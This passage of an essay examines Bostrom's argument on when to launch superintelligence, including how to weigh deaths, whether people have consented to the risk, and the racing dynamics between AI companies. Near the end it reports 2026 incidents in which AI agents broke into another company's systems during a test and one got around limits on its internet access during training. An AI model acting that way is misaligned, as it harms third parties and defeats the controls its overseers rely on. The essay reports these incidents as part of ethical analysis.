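Bostrom also considers whether people should wait for safer technology. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. According to his basic formula, the best policy is to wait about nine years and then launch at a risk of nearly 19 percent. By that point, the danger of dying before the launch outweighs the further reduction in risk from more research.

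If each death caused by the launch counted five times as much as a death from other causes, the best policy would be to wait about 24 years, until the risk was below 4 percent. But at the death rate Bostrom assumes, nearly half the people now alive would die before then. The stricter standard can be very bad for the people who would have survived an earlier launch.

However, the assumed death rate makes a delay of a year or two look about three times as harmful as it is. Bostrom has 2.5 percent of people die each year so that they live an average of 40 more years, which means about 200 million deaths in the first year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. The assumption is less misleading for long delays, because many more of the people now alive will die each year once they are old.

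More elaborate versions of Bostrom's model discount future years, give more weight to better lives or assume people are less willing to gamble. In most of them, the best delay is still between zero and a few years. He thinks a pause would be most useful after developers have built a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it widely, because they could then test the actual system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". So even on his view, a developer who has AGI may have to hold it back for months or years.

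*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not claim to settle what anyone should do. It considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. A note at the top of a forum version adds that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. Häggström suspects that readers in positions of power will ignore these qualifications.

A deeper problem with the surgery comparison is that a patient accepts a risk to her own life for her own benefit, whereas superintelligence could kill some people and benefit others. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that the probability of disaster could also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass his simplest test. Such a launch might improve everyone's prospects beforehand, as an organ lottery might,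 but a surgeon may not kill 96 patients to cure four. The comparison is therefore much stronger when everyone will live or die together.

### A two-year delay

Whether to launch now or never is mostly a question of proportionality, while whether to launch now or later is a question of necessity, because launching later is a less dangerous way to get most of the same benefits. The extra weight given to bystanders matters most in the choice between now and later.

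Suppose that waiting two years to launch superintelligence would reduce the risk of it killing all eight billion people from 5 percent to 4.5 percent. Waiting would prevent 40 million expected deaths, but launching immediately would save 50 million people who would otherwise die during those two years. These figures are invented. At the current rate, about 124 million people will die in two years, so saving 50 million would require superintelligence to quickly save about two in five of them.

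| Weight of each death the launch causes | Weighted deaths prevented by waiting | Lives lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 million | 50 million | Go ahead |
| 2 | 80 million | 50 million | Wait |
| 5 | 200 million | 50 million | Wait |

If all deaths count equally, the developer should go ahead, because waiting would lead to ten million more deaths than it prevented. If deaths the developer causes count five times as much as deaths it fails to prevent, it should wait, and the same is true for any ratio above 1.25. If superintelligence could save all 124 million, the ratio would have to be above 3.1 to justify waiting.

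Counting years of life would not change this calculation much. Someone killed by an early launch might have survived a later one and lived for centuries, and someone who dies of cancer during the delay might have done the same after an early launch. The enormous life expectancy that dominates Bostrom's first calculation therefore counts on both sides here. He makes a similar point when he says the result depends on the balance between dying before AGI arrives and dying because the launch goes wrong.

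He could still object to a ratio of five. The launch endangers the same people it is meant to save, and McMahan requires much less to justify harming someone for her own benefit. If a death caused by the launch counted only slightly more than a death from disease, say 1.2 times, the 40 million would count as 48 million and the developer could go ahead.

But a decision that benefits people on average may not benefit each of them. An immediate launch would lower the average person's risk of dying in the two years by 0.625 percentage points and add half a point from the launch itself, leaving that person slightly better off. For a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, Bostrom gives a yearly risk of death of 0.05 to 0.08 percent. Waiting two years would expose her to a risk of at most 0.16 percent but avoid the added half a point, so she is not an expected beneficiary of launching now.

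The launch might be the only hope for a man with advanced cancer. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He thinks giving priority to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier still. Contractualists who compare individual prospects might agree, since the dying man has far more at stake than the 20-year-old.

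However, their complaints differ in kind, because the dying man wants the developer to rescue him, while the 20-year-old wants it not to kill her. If there were only one of each, the dying man could not demand that a doctor save him by a method with a serious chance of killing her. With millions of people on both sides, the developer can appeal to the lesser evil, but that brings back the question of how much more a death it causes should count than one it fails to prevent.

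Nobody can measure a change of half a percentage point in the risk of extinction. The figures that Amodei, Aaronson and others give are judgements, and they differ by far more than that. A developer would have to decide without knowing whether waiting would save 40 million lives on average, 400 million, or none. The more weight it gives to the deaths it might cause, the smaller the improvement in safety needed to justify waiting. If it counts a death it causes as five times as bad as one it fails to prevent, an eighth of a percentage point would be enough.

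### Whether people have agreed to the risk

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom and Amodei, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a chance of living to 1,000. If he is right, imposing that trade on them for their own good would be paternalistic. Patients can refuse surgery, and unlike an unconscious patient, most of the world's people could answer if someone asked them.

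If everyone had to consent, one refusal would stop the project, and the same rule would stop almost any large undertaking. Häggström does not require unanimity. In 2025 he called for democratic elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

Even if most people voted for superintelligence, the farmer in Peru would not have given up her right not to be killed. A fair vote would still be better than letting a few executives decide. Developers would also learn from it how many people wanted the benefit they were offering.

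The evidence so far suggests that most people do not want superintelligence on the present terms. In October 2025, a group of public figures called for a ban on developing it until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* complained that companies were pursuing the technology without broad public consent. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates.

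Polls are better evidence of public opinion than petitions, because people who sign a petition are not a fair sample of the public. A reader's comment on the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) cites a poll published with the statement. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development, and 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban, polled only Americans, according to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*. The results might be different in a poorer country, where more people die early of diseases that AI might help to cure, or if the question had mentioned those deaths.

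Suppose, though, that 64 percent of the world's people refused a launch now. Under Parry's Proportionate Consent Requirement, the developer would have to leave out the benefits to everyone who validly refused them. If those who refused were as likely as others to be among the 50 million people saved, only 18 million lives would still count in favour of launching. This is fewer than the 40 million expected deaths, so the developer should wait even if all deaths count equally.

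This probably infers too much from a poll. Someone who wants AI proven safe first objects to the danger but may be very keen on the cures. Few respondents are likely to have considered that they might die while waiting. The poll is better evidence against a claim of hypothetical consent. A developer can hardly say that people would agree to the risk if asked, when most of those polled said they wanted to wait.

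### Whether others would build it anyway

The example of the two-year delay assumes that whoever decides can make the whole world wait, which a single company usually cannot do. If it stops, a competitor may launch when the company would have, with fewer precautions, and stopping will have prevented nothing.

This is the best argument for continuing, because the people put at risk are also the people protected. Suppose that a company, Careful, would impose a 5 percent risk of killing everyone, and its rival, Reckless, a 10 percent risk. (These figures are also invented.) If Reckless is certain to launch unless Careful does so first, Careful halves the farmer's risk by launching. She is then an expected beneficiary, so Careful may be justified even though she keeps her right not to be harmed.

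The argument depends on three assumptions. Careful's launch must stop Reckless from launching too, since otherwise the farmer faces a combined risk of 14.5 percent. Careful must be safer than Reckless, which each company tends to believe about itself. Reckless must also be likely enough to launch if Careful stops. If the chance of that were only 40 percent, the farmer's risk would be 4 percent without Careful's launch and 5 percent with it. Careful's launch would then increase her risk and need a full lesser-evil justification.

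Critics of racing mostly attack the assumption about likelihood, because a company's own conduct affects that likelihood. Reckless may be racing mainly because Careful is, in which case Careful cannot cite the race as proof that stopping would be useless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rival is not certain to race, and that countries can make it less likely through cooperation and perhaps deterrence. They concede that racing might be justified against a rival who was certain to race. In 2025, they did not think that countries were yet in such a race, though they noted that many politicians talked as if it had begun.

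The industry's history gives the critics some support. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence to benefit humanity. According to Häggström, OpenAI's founders acted partly from distrust of DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI later led others to start Anthropic and xAI. Each group had a reason to think the world would be safer if it built superintelligence first, and the result was four companies instead of one. Häggström adds that "someone else will do it" may explain a company's actions without excusing them. A hired killer who takes a job because another killer would have taken it still violates his victim's right not to be killed.

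Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote that policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Bostrom writes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. If every company adopted Anthropic's condition and none had a significant lead, none would pause. Each could truthfully say that the others were still going, even if all of them would have preferred to stop together.

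The policy is not unreasonable for a company that believes a pause would only hand the lead to someone more dangerous. But such a company could also promise to stop if its competitors do. On the target-centred view of necessity, a person who could avoid harming a bystander by persuading somebody else to act may have to try. A company that thinks only a joint pause would help should at least seek one.

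Both OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some of their work. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's account, adds that the company kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

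OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The company said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models could use outside tools. The Associated Press reported, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

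The August pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop some of its work without waiting for its competitors to agree. A developer that says competition prevents it from pausing for even a few weeks of safety work is therefore hard to believe. The pauses are much weaker evidence that a two-year delay is possible, because they lasted only weeks and covered only some kinds of work. Both companies were also responding to problems with their own systems, so their pauses do not show that one would stop because the other had.

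A longer pause would probably need governments, and Bostrom lists many ways this could go wrong. Developers might move to less careful countries, or armies might continue in secret. Companies might keep improving their chips and methods in the meantime, so that AI advanced more suddenly once the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. A delay likely to have these effects might not reduce the risk by half a percentage point, or at all, in which case it would not be the safer alternative that the two-year example assumes.

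His warnings apply less to the short pause he favours, in which a company that is ahead uses its lead to test a finished system. If two countries are level, he suggests that both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the computers are idle. The argument for going ahead because others will build such systems anyway is weakest where nobody has seriously proposed an agreement like this to them.
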